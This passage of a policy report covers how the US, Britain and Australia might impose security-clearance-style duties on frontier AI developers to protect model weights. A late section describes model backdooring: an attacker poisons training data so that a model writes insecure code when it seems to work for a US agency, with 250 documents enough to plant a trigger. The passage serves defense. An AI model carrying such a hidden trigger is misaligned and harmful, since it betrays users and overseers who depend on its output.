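The June order shows that the government can quickly make an unwilling developer withdraw a product, even on a doubtful legal basis. It is weaker evidence that the government could impose lasting security duties, because both sides wanted a quick settlement. The R Street Institute also objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can count chips by serial number, but they can't track copies of a model's weights that way because the copies have no serial numbers.

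### Voluntary measures since June

The other federal measures of 2026 have mostly relied on cooperation:

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Security duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No | None |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, 5 June | No | None, but agencies are to help industry secure data centers and AI technology |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | No | Voluntary promises about internal controls and audits |
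| Executive Order 14434, 29 September | No | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, since 4 October | It has announced no binding rules | None so far |

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) treats cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to a model. It does not tell developers how to protect their own copies, and it rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license.

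The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Ten days after the order, the letter to Anthropic gave developers a reason to cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that by August the White House and developers were working on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were criticizing the approach as "ad-hoc".

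Leaders of six technology companies signed the September accord. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary promises can influence what courts and regulators later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Executive Order 14434, from the same day as the accord, mainly tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It also gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. That definition could affect which companies a future law covers.

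President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on 12 October that it was preparing recommendations. He suggested that independent auditors could report to developers' boards, while the government could still check the auditors' work and take enforcement action, MeriTalk reports. Such audits could cover the security of model weights, but Kupor proposed no specific rule.

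Another member, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, has been more forceful, vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign state actors, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The task force could prosecute someone who steals model weights, but it does not set rules for protecting them.

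The Cairo Review predicts that government pressure will produce a regime much like the defense industry's, with private ownership, security clearances and mandatory reporting. It predicts that crises will drive this more than legislation. So far, the pressure on Anthropic has produced better safeguards and earlier government access to its models. These are easier for a company to concede than giving the government a say over its investors or directors.

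### Objections a developer could raise

A developer could claim that security rules restrict free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to classify as speech, because people cannot read them the way they read source code. The claim would be strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights, since a secrecy rule would stop it. A developer that already keeps its weights secret would have a weak claim against a rule requiring it to secure them properly, because the rule would not prevent it from saying anything.

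The government's motive would also matter, as it did in Anthropic's First Amendment case in California. A rule that applied equally to every developer above a set threshold would be much easier to defend than an order against one company.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets. If officials shared a developer's training methods with a competitor, the developer might have a strong claim for compensation. Ordinary security costs are different, because the developer would still own its weights and could still sell access to them. The Court also found no taking where a company had submitted its data knowing how the government could use it, so clear rules set in advance would help the government.

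A developer could also argue that Congress never authorized the duties. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Requiring clearances for the leaders of some of the world's most valuable companies would probably count as such a power. Supporters of executive power can reply that courts should defer more to the President on national security, a view that Justice Brett Kavanaugh has endorsed. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that emergency economic powers do not include the power to impose tariffs, even though the government had linked the tariffs to foreign threats. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

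The President probably could not impose these duties using constitutional powers alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Imposing security rules is less drastic than seizing a company, but it would face the same objection without a statute. That objection would largely disappear if Congress passed one.

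### What a new law would need

The industrial security program depends on consent, so imposing its duties on an unwilling developer would require a new law. That law would need to cover any developer that has certain models, whether or not it holds a contract or a clearance. Developers would also need to be able to tell whether the law covers them, which would be difficult if the threshold were a classified test like the one in Executive Order 14409. RUSI contrasts that order with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials can demand documents and evaluate a model. Congress could publish the general threshold and keep only the most sensitive test questions secret.

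The law would also have to name the duties, because a court might not read a general power over "AI security" to include vetting employees or restricting shareholders. Congress would need to authorize government background checks on staff who have no access to classified information, give those who fail a right to reasons and an appeal, and say how the checks fit with state employment law. It would also have to state which foreign ties matter among investors and directors, and what the government may do about them.

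Inspections need their own legal basis. Cleared companies agree to them, but an unwilling developer could invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must have the chance for a neutral review before it is penalized for refusing an inspection, except in a few closely regulated industries. A warrant procedure would meet this requirement without warning a developer that inspectors were coming. The law should also punish officials who leak trade secrets and compensate a developer when an order takes its property.

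The government would still need a way to act quickly if it learned that someone was about to steal a model. Congress could allow emergency orders that expire after a fixed period unless officials give written reasons and a court has had a chance to review them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes.

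The proposals the Congressional Research Service described in July 2026 dealt mainly with testing and transparency. If Congress passed only those, the government could learn much more about what a model can do, but a developer without classified contracts could still decide who may copy the weights.

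## How do Britain and Australia run their own programs?

Britain and Australia also clear private companies to hold defense secrets, but they differ on when a company can join. Britain, like the United States, admits a company only once a contract requires it. Australia lets any Australian business join at the lowest level while the business looks for its first defense contract. An AI developer with no classified work could therefore join Australia's program through an Australian subsidiary, but it could not join Britain's. Both programs exist to protect government information, so neither would require the developer to treat its own model weights as a state secret.

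### British clearances cover one site at a time

In Britain, a facility security clearance (formerly "List X" status) lets a company keep material classified SECRET or above on its own premises, or CONFIDENTIAL or above if the material comes from foreign partners. Each clearance covers one site, so a large company may need several, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024).

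A sponsor must request a company's clearance. The sponsor can be a government department, a cleared supplier that wants to subcontract classified work, NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain. A company whose staff see secrets only away from its own premises can apply for a separate status, Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA). The UK Government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) requires only that the company supply vetted workers for government contracts or certain international ones.

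Suppliers can bid without a clearance, and officials are not allowed to favor bidders that already have one. If a bidder needs to hold classified documents to prepare its bid, the Ministry of Defence can grant a provisional clearance. The winner must have a full clearance before it gets the contract. The contract comes with a Security Aspects Letter, which tells the company which parts of the work are secret. This letter is the legal basis for prosecuting a contractor under the Official Secrets Act, according to the ministry's web page on its *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, which clears and inspects defense suppliers.

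In Britain, each cleared company must name a board member responsible for security, called the board-level contact, and a facility security controller who manages it day to day. Both must pass government vetting and be British nationals, although dual nationals can qualify. At least half of the directors must also be British nationals living in the UK. If the board is split equally, a British chair must have the casting vote. The ministry can insist on a British majority if the company holds particularly large amounts of classified material or works on critical national infrastructure. The American program has no nationality quota for directors and instead clears or excludes each one individually.

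Britain defines FOCI almost exactly as the United States does, and the Ministry of Defence considers similar factors. But British policy relies mainly on the nationality of directors and on security clauses in contracts, and it has no equivalent of the five American mitigation instruments. Companies must also report any change of director and any purchase that raises a foreign holding to 5 percent of their total stock.

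Compliance with the nationality rule is easy to check, but it reveals little about who has power over the directors. A foreign parent could appoint British directors and dismiss them if they displeased it. Under an American proxy agreement, by contrast, the proxy holders can act independently of the owner.

Companies in Britain may tell only government staff and other cleared suppliers that they hold a clearance, because publicity could make a site a target. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which AI developers there have one. In the United States, Anthropic's clearance became public through a court ruling.

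### Britain's investment law covers AI

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to companies whether or not they hold secrets. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas. These include AI and critical suppliers to government, a category that covers every company with a facility security clearance. A deal completed without this required approval has no legal effect.

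The 2021 regulations cover AI companies only if they research, develop or produce AI for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. A frontier AI developer would probably be covered, because its models can recognize objects in pictures and find flaws in software. The government consulted in 2025 on changing the definitions, so investors would need to check the current wording.

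The act differs from CFIUS review in two ways. It requires British buyers, as well as foreign ones, to notify the government, and it lets ministers review purchases of assets, including trade secrets and software, even when the buyer acquires no shares. In 2022, the government used this second power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could use the same power to examine a deal that gave a foreign company a copy of a developer's model weights.

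Investors mostly do not have to notify the government when they buy small stakes. SoftBank expected to own 13 percent of OpenAI, and a stake of that size in a British developer would be below the threshold. Ministers can still call in a smaller investment that gives the buyer material influence over the company. They cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the act covers deals only from November 2020 onward.

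### Australia lets companies join early

Australia's Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) is a membership scheme. Until April 2019, a company needed a defense contract to apply. Now any Australian business that wants to become a defense supplier can apply, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026). A business without a contract should apply for Entry Level and must justify any request for a higher level. Companies must be members to do certain work, such as supplying weapons, guarding bases, or handling information classified PROTECTED or above outside the department's own facilities and networks.

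The program has four levels:

| Membership level | Highest classification the member can handle |
|---|---|
| Entry Level | OFFICIAL: Sensitive |
| Level 1 | PROTECTED |
| Level 2 | SECRET |
| Level 3 | TOP SECRET |

Members hold a level in each of four areas: security governance, personnel security, physical security, and information and cyber security. The levels can differ between areas. A consulting firm whose staff work with secret documents only at a military base might need Level 2 for personnel but Entry Level for its own offices. The firm's governance level must match the highest of the other three.

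Even at Entry Level, a company must appoint a chief security officer, who is a director or senior executive, and a security officer. One person can hold both posts, but any holder must be an Australian citizen who is able to get a clearance. The company must also screen its workers, keep a register of contacts with foreigners, and train staff to recognize insider threats. It must meet the second of three maturity levels in the Essential Eight, a government set of basic cyber defenses such as prompt software updates and multi-step login. This requirement applies to all the corporate systems the company uses to correspond with the department, so it covers some ordinary office networks that the American program would not.

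The phrase "used to correspond with Defence" would limit what the requirement covers at an AI developer. The developer could secure its email and office computers but keep its weights on a training cluster that never communicates with the department. The requirement would not cover that cluster.

Applicants also declare their foreign directors, shareholders, revenue, investments and agreements. The Australian Department of Defence uses this information to assess how much control foreign interests have and passes it to the officials who award contracts. A foreign tie can affect a particular contract even if the company remains a member. Australia's published rules, like Britain's, have no standard set of agreements for limiting a foreign owner's votes.

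Members of Australia's Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) must report foreign joint ventures, significant business with foreign companies and any foreign nationals they hire. The Australian Department of Defence's *Requirements of a DISP Member* (2026), a factsheet from August, adds that a board of Australian citizens, or an equivalent body, must agree to the company's annual security report. The January rules it cites require the executive's agreement but do not mention citizenship. If the department enforces the factsheet's version, the Australian subsidiary of an American developer might need a separate group of Australian citizens to approve its report.

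The factsheet also prohibits storing or processing the department's data in jurisdictions where foreign governments have ways to access it. Read literally, this rule could stop a member from sending such data to an AI model running in the United States, where courts can order companies to hand over information.

### What the Australian auditor found

Opening the program attracted more companies than the department could process. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in its 2021–22 report that the department had received 1,267 applications by June 2021. The department had granted 657 memberships since the 2019 change, and 591 applications were still pending. Of those, 237 came from companies that already had defense contracts. Applications took an average of 6.6 months to process.

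The auditors judged the department's administration of the program's contract requirements only "partially effective". The department had 16,503 active contracts worth A$202.4 billion but did not know which of them required membership. It had completed four in-depth audits of members. In nine known major security incidents, it had used none of the contractual, criminal or financial penalties available to it.

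The department accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, but some problems lasted for years. In a December 2024 update to a parliamentary committee, the Australian Government (2024) reported that it was still building a central register of contracts. It had identified about 4,000 contracts at the OFFICIAL level that required membership and about 5,000 more that might. It had also set up a team to handle difficult cases, including program members with a high risk of foreign influence, and expected to finish the first cases under a new non-compliance process in 2025.

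AIDN's *Defence Industry Security Program*, an undated notice that a defense industry association republished from a government support office, put the program's membership at more than 1,400 and expected it to reach 2,000 before the end of 2025. The notice also described a new backlog, which led the department to give priority to companies that had contracts or were bidding for them. A company with neither could still apply but might wait a long time. A program that invited AI developers to join voluntarily would face the same problem if it grew faster than its staff.

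### Three choices compared

| Choice | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter, and when | A sponsored company that needs access to classified information | A sponsored company that needs to keep classified material at its site | Any Australian business at Entry Level; higher levels need a justification |
| How the government judges foreign ownership | By the foreign interest's power, with five standard instruments to limit it | By a similar test, plus a minimum share of British directors | By a similar test, which also informs decisions on individual contracts |
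| Who checks compliance | Mostly one agency, DCSA | Each department checks its own suppliers | The Department of Defence, or a third party it nominates |

Britain's Industry Security Assurance Centre should visit sites that hold TOP SECRET material every year and sites that hold nothing above SECRET every two years. The UK Ministry of Defence does not say in its policy how often the centre meets this schedule. Australia requires an annual report from every member of its program but chooses members for desk audits according to risk. Its in-depth audits include site inspections and interviews with security, personnel and computer staff.

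The American and Australian audits point to the same weakness. Both countries wrote detailed duties for companies but hired too few people to check that companies met them. In the United States, DCSA has completed less than half of its required reviews. No comparable audit figures for Britain are available here, so it is unclear whether Britain does better.

### How secrets cross borders

Before one country recognizes another's clearances, the two governments sign a bilateral security agreement, promising to protect each other's classified information to an equivalent standard. Each government can then vouch for its own companies and people, so the other does not have to repeat the investigation. For example, a foreign company cannot join Australia's program, but it can work on Australian classified contracts if its government has an agreement with Australia and confirms the company's clearance.

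Britain's assurance centre similarly checks the status of foreign sites through their national security authorities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), last updated in June 2026, lists separate arrangements with Australia and Canada for handling classified material. A recognised clearance shows that someone is eligible to receive secrets, but the country that owns a secret still decides whether to share it.

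Section 117.19 of the manual sets the international rules for American contractors. A contractor needs government authorization before disclosing classified information to any foreign person, including an employee of its own foreign subsidiary. Classified material normally travels through government channels. A contractor's employees abroad can store US classified material only at sites under US government control, such as an embassy or a military base.

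A British contractor who wants to visit the United States to discuss classified material must normally apply at least 35 working days ahead, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. An approval for recurring visits can last a year, so the wait matters most at the start of a project. Even so, the system suits scheduled meetings better than the daily exchange of experiments between two laboratories.

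### A laboratory in London

These rules would affect Google DeepMind more than any other developer, because many of its researchers work in London. Staff in London and California can currently share its unclassified model weights, subject to export controls.

If the US government classified the weights, Google would need permission to let the London staff keep using them, and could not simply store a copy in its British offices. Some of the staff could still get access without being US citizens. The United States could sponsor the London site for a British clearance, Britain could vet the staff, and Washington could then authorize the release of particular information to them. Even Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, could get access this way.

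The arrangement would still leave gaps. Security agreements normally forbid passing information to citizens of a third country without the owner's consent, so a French or Indian researcher in London might need separate approval. The United States might refuse to share its most sensitive information with anyone abroad. Britain would have to assess Alphabet as a foreign owner, even though the US government regards it as American. The London company could meet the board rule by appointing enough British directors, but Alphabet would still control its budget and computers.

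OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London. They could keep classified work in the United States more easily than Google could, as long as their British staff did not need the same weights.

Neither Britain's 2024 policy nor Australia's 2026 rules and factsheet set special requirements for AI developers or model weights. Britain has instead made voluntary agreements with some developers, including memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These are not legally binding and do not require the companies to get security clearances for their directors or researchers.

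## How would a comparable regime for AI developers be built, and does the model fit?

Most proposals for securing frontier AI borrow methods from the industrial security program, such as background checks and inspections. They differ more on what should bring a company under the rules. A company enters the program because it needs access to government secrets. Several proposals would instead cover a developer because its model is dangerous or valuable, so the rules could apply to weights the developer trained with its own money.

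### Four approaches from RAND

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares existing American security regimes to find lessons for AI. The report gives the number of cases as seven but lists eight, including the industrial security program and the rules for nuclear power plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards.

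One objection is that the program solves a different problem from the one AI developers pose. It protects the government's own secrets, and a company can avoid its rules by giving up classified work. By contrast, the government regulates nuclear plants partly because the owner would bear only some of the cost of a disaster and might spend too little on preventing one.

The report offers four approaches for AI, which the authors rate as follows:

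| Approach | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | Developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
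| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little data to tell which existing regimes produced the best security, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI developers.

Their plan for a law is the most detailed. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect developers of the most powerful models and have government hackers test their defenses. Developers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. For the worst failures, fines might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days. After that, the regulator's main threat would be its power to halt training or the release of a model.

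The cases also show why inspections matter. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that had not consistently implemented required controls, including multifactor authentication.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program is a closer legal precedent for AI than the industrial security program. It covered private plants because of the chemicals they held, whether or not they had government contracts. Each plant wrote its own plan to meet 18 security standards and had its staff checked against a terrorist watchlist, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. The law behind the program expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the standards. A law for AI developers could also cover companies based on what they hold, and take its vetting methods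 from the industrial security program.

### How far the proposals would go

The most modest idea is to bring more developers into the existing program. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes helping AI companies get and keep facility clearances from DCSA, training facility security officers, and building similar vetting systems inside the companies. A cleared developer could receive classified warnings about foreign spies, but its weights would remain unclassified.

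The paper draws on the views of more than 20 AI leaders, officials and experts. Personnel vetting is not among the ten priorities they rated most important. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security, and it discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the paper's recommendations.

Developers can copy parts of the clearance system without the government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sorts staff into five levels according to their access to models and critical systems. At the lowest level, employees undergo baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the highest, they face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave, and must work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. The standard acknowledges that companies may still need government help to keep out the spies it is meant to stop.

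Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024, and it aims to protect models from the most capable foreign states. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should develop the means to reach that level before it needs them. Under this plan, DCSA would help design screening for AI staff. The government would also own highly secure data centers and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo expects these data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars.

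Nevo is also a senior author of Gekker and colleagues' paper and advised on Mitch and colleagues' report. Agreement among the three proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them for safety and disclose more about their work, while the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights. High-risk models and the methods for building them would become state secrets under a new classification system. Their developers' staff would need federal clearances, and the government would audit their data centers.

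In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together. The American national security community would run physical, computer and personnel security. The partners would begin with a pilot project and eventually merge competing projects into it. Belfield assumes that the largest training runs will become too expensive for almost any single company, and accepts that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if they do not.

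### Two designs for one developer

Fernhill is a hypothetical AI developer with 3,000 employees and millions of customers. Of its 1,500 researchers, 300 are not US citizens. Thirty engineers can copy the complete weights of its best model. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 6 percent of Fernhill, with no voting or other rights, and a company in that state runs a data center that serves Fernhill's customers there. Fifty employees work on classified projects for American agencies.

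The first design is a cleared enclave under the existing program. The second is a new law that applies to the whole company once it has a sufficiently powerful model.

| | Cleared enclave | Company-wide duties |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | Agency documents and the copy of the model in the enclave | Every copy of the weights, including those that serve customers |
| Who undergoes vetting | The 50 employees, the chief executive, the chair and the security officials | The 30 engineers and anyone who could disable the protections, with lighter checks for others |
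| What the fund must accept | Disclosure, and no access to classified information | Disclosure, and no access to weights or training methods |
| What the data center partner must accept | Disclosure of its contract with Fernhill | Inspections, and limits on who can reach the machines |
| What stays open | The main weights, the training cluster and most of the research | Models below the threshold, customers' use of the model, and foreign developers |

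The enclave would be much easier to set up because it needs no new law. The fund's small passive stake would probably lead to a board resolution at most. But the enclave would leave the main weights exposed, and the 30 engineers who can copy them might never have a government background check.

Under the company-wide design, most of the 300 foreign researchers could keep their jobs, because only people who could copy the weights or disable the protections would need full vetting. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could investigate some foreign nationals without granting them clearances, although it would need new legal authority.

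The Gulf data center would be the hardest part. If the host country refused to admit American inspectors, Fernhill would have to serve customers there from elsewhere or offer only weaker models. The partner would lose more than the fund would, even though the fund is the shareholder.

The second design would not fit a developer that publishes its weights, since securing a file makes no sense if anyone can download it. Congress would have to either prohibit publication above the threshold or accept that the law would not cover these models.

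Fernhill could also operate under both designs. Unlike the company-wide rules, the enclave would protect the agencies' information from most of Fernhill's staff.

### When the duties should begin

Arnold would decide which models are high-risk by looking at abilities such as strategic planning, autonomous decision-making and potential military use. These are close to the abilities that make a stolen model dangerous. But developers often discover them only after training, when the weights may already have been on a poorly protected network for months.

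Belfield therefore prefers a threshold based on computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance. Mitch and colleagues also use computing power, measured by the number of floating point operations (basic computer calculations) performed in training. Their strictest tier starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, according to Belfield, so it would fall into the middle tier.

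Computing power is a poor long-term measure of a model's danger because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of calculations. A fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power and cover a harmless one trained with a lot. The law could require basic protection from the first day of any large planned training run, then use tests of the finished model to decide whether stricter rules should apply. Nevo's secure data centers could also take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

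### Need to know, and a file that everyone uses

The industrial security program mainly controls who can read a secret. Anyone who reads a classified document learns what it contains, so the company has to decide who may see it. But people can use a model without possessing its weights, as Fernhill's customers do. Need to know is therefore a good rule for deciding who may copy the weights, but not who may use the model.

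Technical limits can enforce that difference. Nevo recommends restricting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. If Fernhill's file were 600 gigabytes and those systems could send out only 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 120 days to copy it. Text answers are small, so such a limit might be practical for a chatbot, though engineers would still need a guarded way to move the full file when they updated the model.

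The program is also a useful model for dealing with suppliers. A contractor cannot pass classified work to an uncleared company, and a law could similarly stop a developer from putting protected weights in a data center that did not meet the same standards. Other features would carry over with few changes, including a named executive accountable for security, a program to detect insider threats, and continuing checks on owners.

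However, the program has no rule for stopping someone from running a stolen file. After a classified document is stolen, the company reports it and the government can change its plans, but nobody can undo what the thief has learned. Developers may be able to prevent the use of stolen weights by encrypting the file so that it works only inside approved chips that hold the key. The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked this kind of protection, called confidential computing, fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

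Belfield suggests another barrier, an international agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections of their AI industry. A thief might then lack enough computers to use a stolen model widely. The agreement would do little against governments that already had the chips, and these could include the ones most capable of stealing the weights.

Another gap is that spies may want to change a model rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an attacker could train a hidden behavior into a model, such as writing insecure code whenever it appears to be working for an American agency. The attacker might not need access to the developer. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those models were not at the frontier,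 so the number for a leading model could differ. Background checks cannot stop a stranger from posting such documents online. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking training data, testing finished models and monitoring them in use.

Clearances also apply only to people. A developer may let AI agents write code, run experiments and move files, and some of these agents could have access to the weights. Background checks that rely on interviews with former employers would not work on them. A regime that checked 30 engineers but ignored the agents acting on their behalf would leave a serious gap. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked rules on what agents may do third in importance, well ahead of personnel vetting.

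### Speed and small companies

Belfield expects that rules like those for rooms holding compartmented intelligence would make researchers harder to recruit and keep, and would slow their work. Nevo replies that preparing strong security need not slow anyone down, because developers can wait to use it until a model becomes strategically important. This is a good argument for preparing early, but waiting only postpones the problems Belfield expects.

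Whether strict security is worth the delay depends on how likely theft is. Suppose Fernhill is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would erase its lead. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, its expected lead is four months. If strict security cut the chance to 20 percent but delayed Fernhill by three months, its expected lead would still be four months, so the security would help only if the delay were shorter than that. Nobody has reliable figures for either the delay or the chance of theft, so people can reasonably disagree about how strict the rules should be.

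Smaller companies could suffer more. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for classified information and defense cybersecurity as a barrier to government work. A high threshold would largely avoid this problem, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford a security department. But their plan would require even developers in its lowest tier to register their models and meet basic standards. Congress could drop that tier without weakening protection for the most powerful models.

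A threshold would not protect small suppliers in the same way. A ten-person firm that tests Fernhill's model or maintains its servers might need vetted staff and secure offices because of the model it works on. Fernhill might then choose a large supplier that already has them.

### Outside researchers and whistleblowers

Secrecy could also make models less safe by keeping problems from people who could help fix them. Arnold would classify the methods for building high-risk models, which could include some that outside researchers need to study how the models fail. The finding about 250 malicious documents might be kept secret under such a system because attackers can learn from it how little they need to do. But other developers also learned from its publication that they should check their training data more carefully.

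A narrower law could protect the weights while leaving most findings about a model's behavior public. Independent researchers could test the model through a controlled connection without receiving the weights. Some results, such as a working method for making a weapon, would still need to stay secret. The hardest cases would be findings that help attackers and defenders equally. Officials might classify these too readily because they would be blamed for a leak but not for research that never happened.

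Employees who want to expose poor security face a similar problem. Mitch and colleagues note that former staff of leading AI developers have publicly described a lax approach to safety and security. If the details had been classified, the same disclosures could have led to criminal charges and prison. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but an employee who relied on that rule would take a large personal risk.

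Mitch and colleagues propose letting employees report violations confidentially to the regulator and prohibiting retaliation against them. This would help with most complaints about a company. It would work less well if the regulator had approved the weak security an employee wanted to report, so employees would need another route, such as an independent inspector general or a committee of Congress. Arnold has written books on government secrecy and whistleblowers and recognizes that excessive secrecy can do harm, but his proposal includes no channel for reporting wrongdoing.

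### Power over a general technology

A security regime would give officials influence over a technology that people use for homework, medical research and much else. Officials could use their power to refuse clearances to control who runs a company. DCSA would be a particularly awkward regulator because it is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has already tried to punish one developer for refusing its terms.

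Mitch and colleagues' plan would separate the inspector from the military customer by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a five-member board that the President appoints and the Senate confirms. This would be an improvement, but the regulator would still not be independent of the President. The Commerce Department also issued the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

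Belfield argues that a partnership with allies would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The allies could object to how Washington planned to use a model, but their objections would matter only if they had a real vote or controlled some of the computers. And once the partnership had absorbed its competitors, no separate American developer could refuse the government's demands and offer the public an alternative.

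Supporters of strict security can reply that weak security also gives power to a government, because a foreign state could steal the model. This is a good reason to protect the weights, but not to give officials control over everything else a developer does. Congress could write a security law that covers only who can copy or alter the weights, and not what a model may refuse to do.
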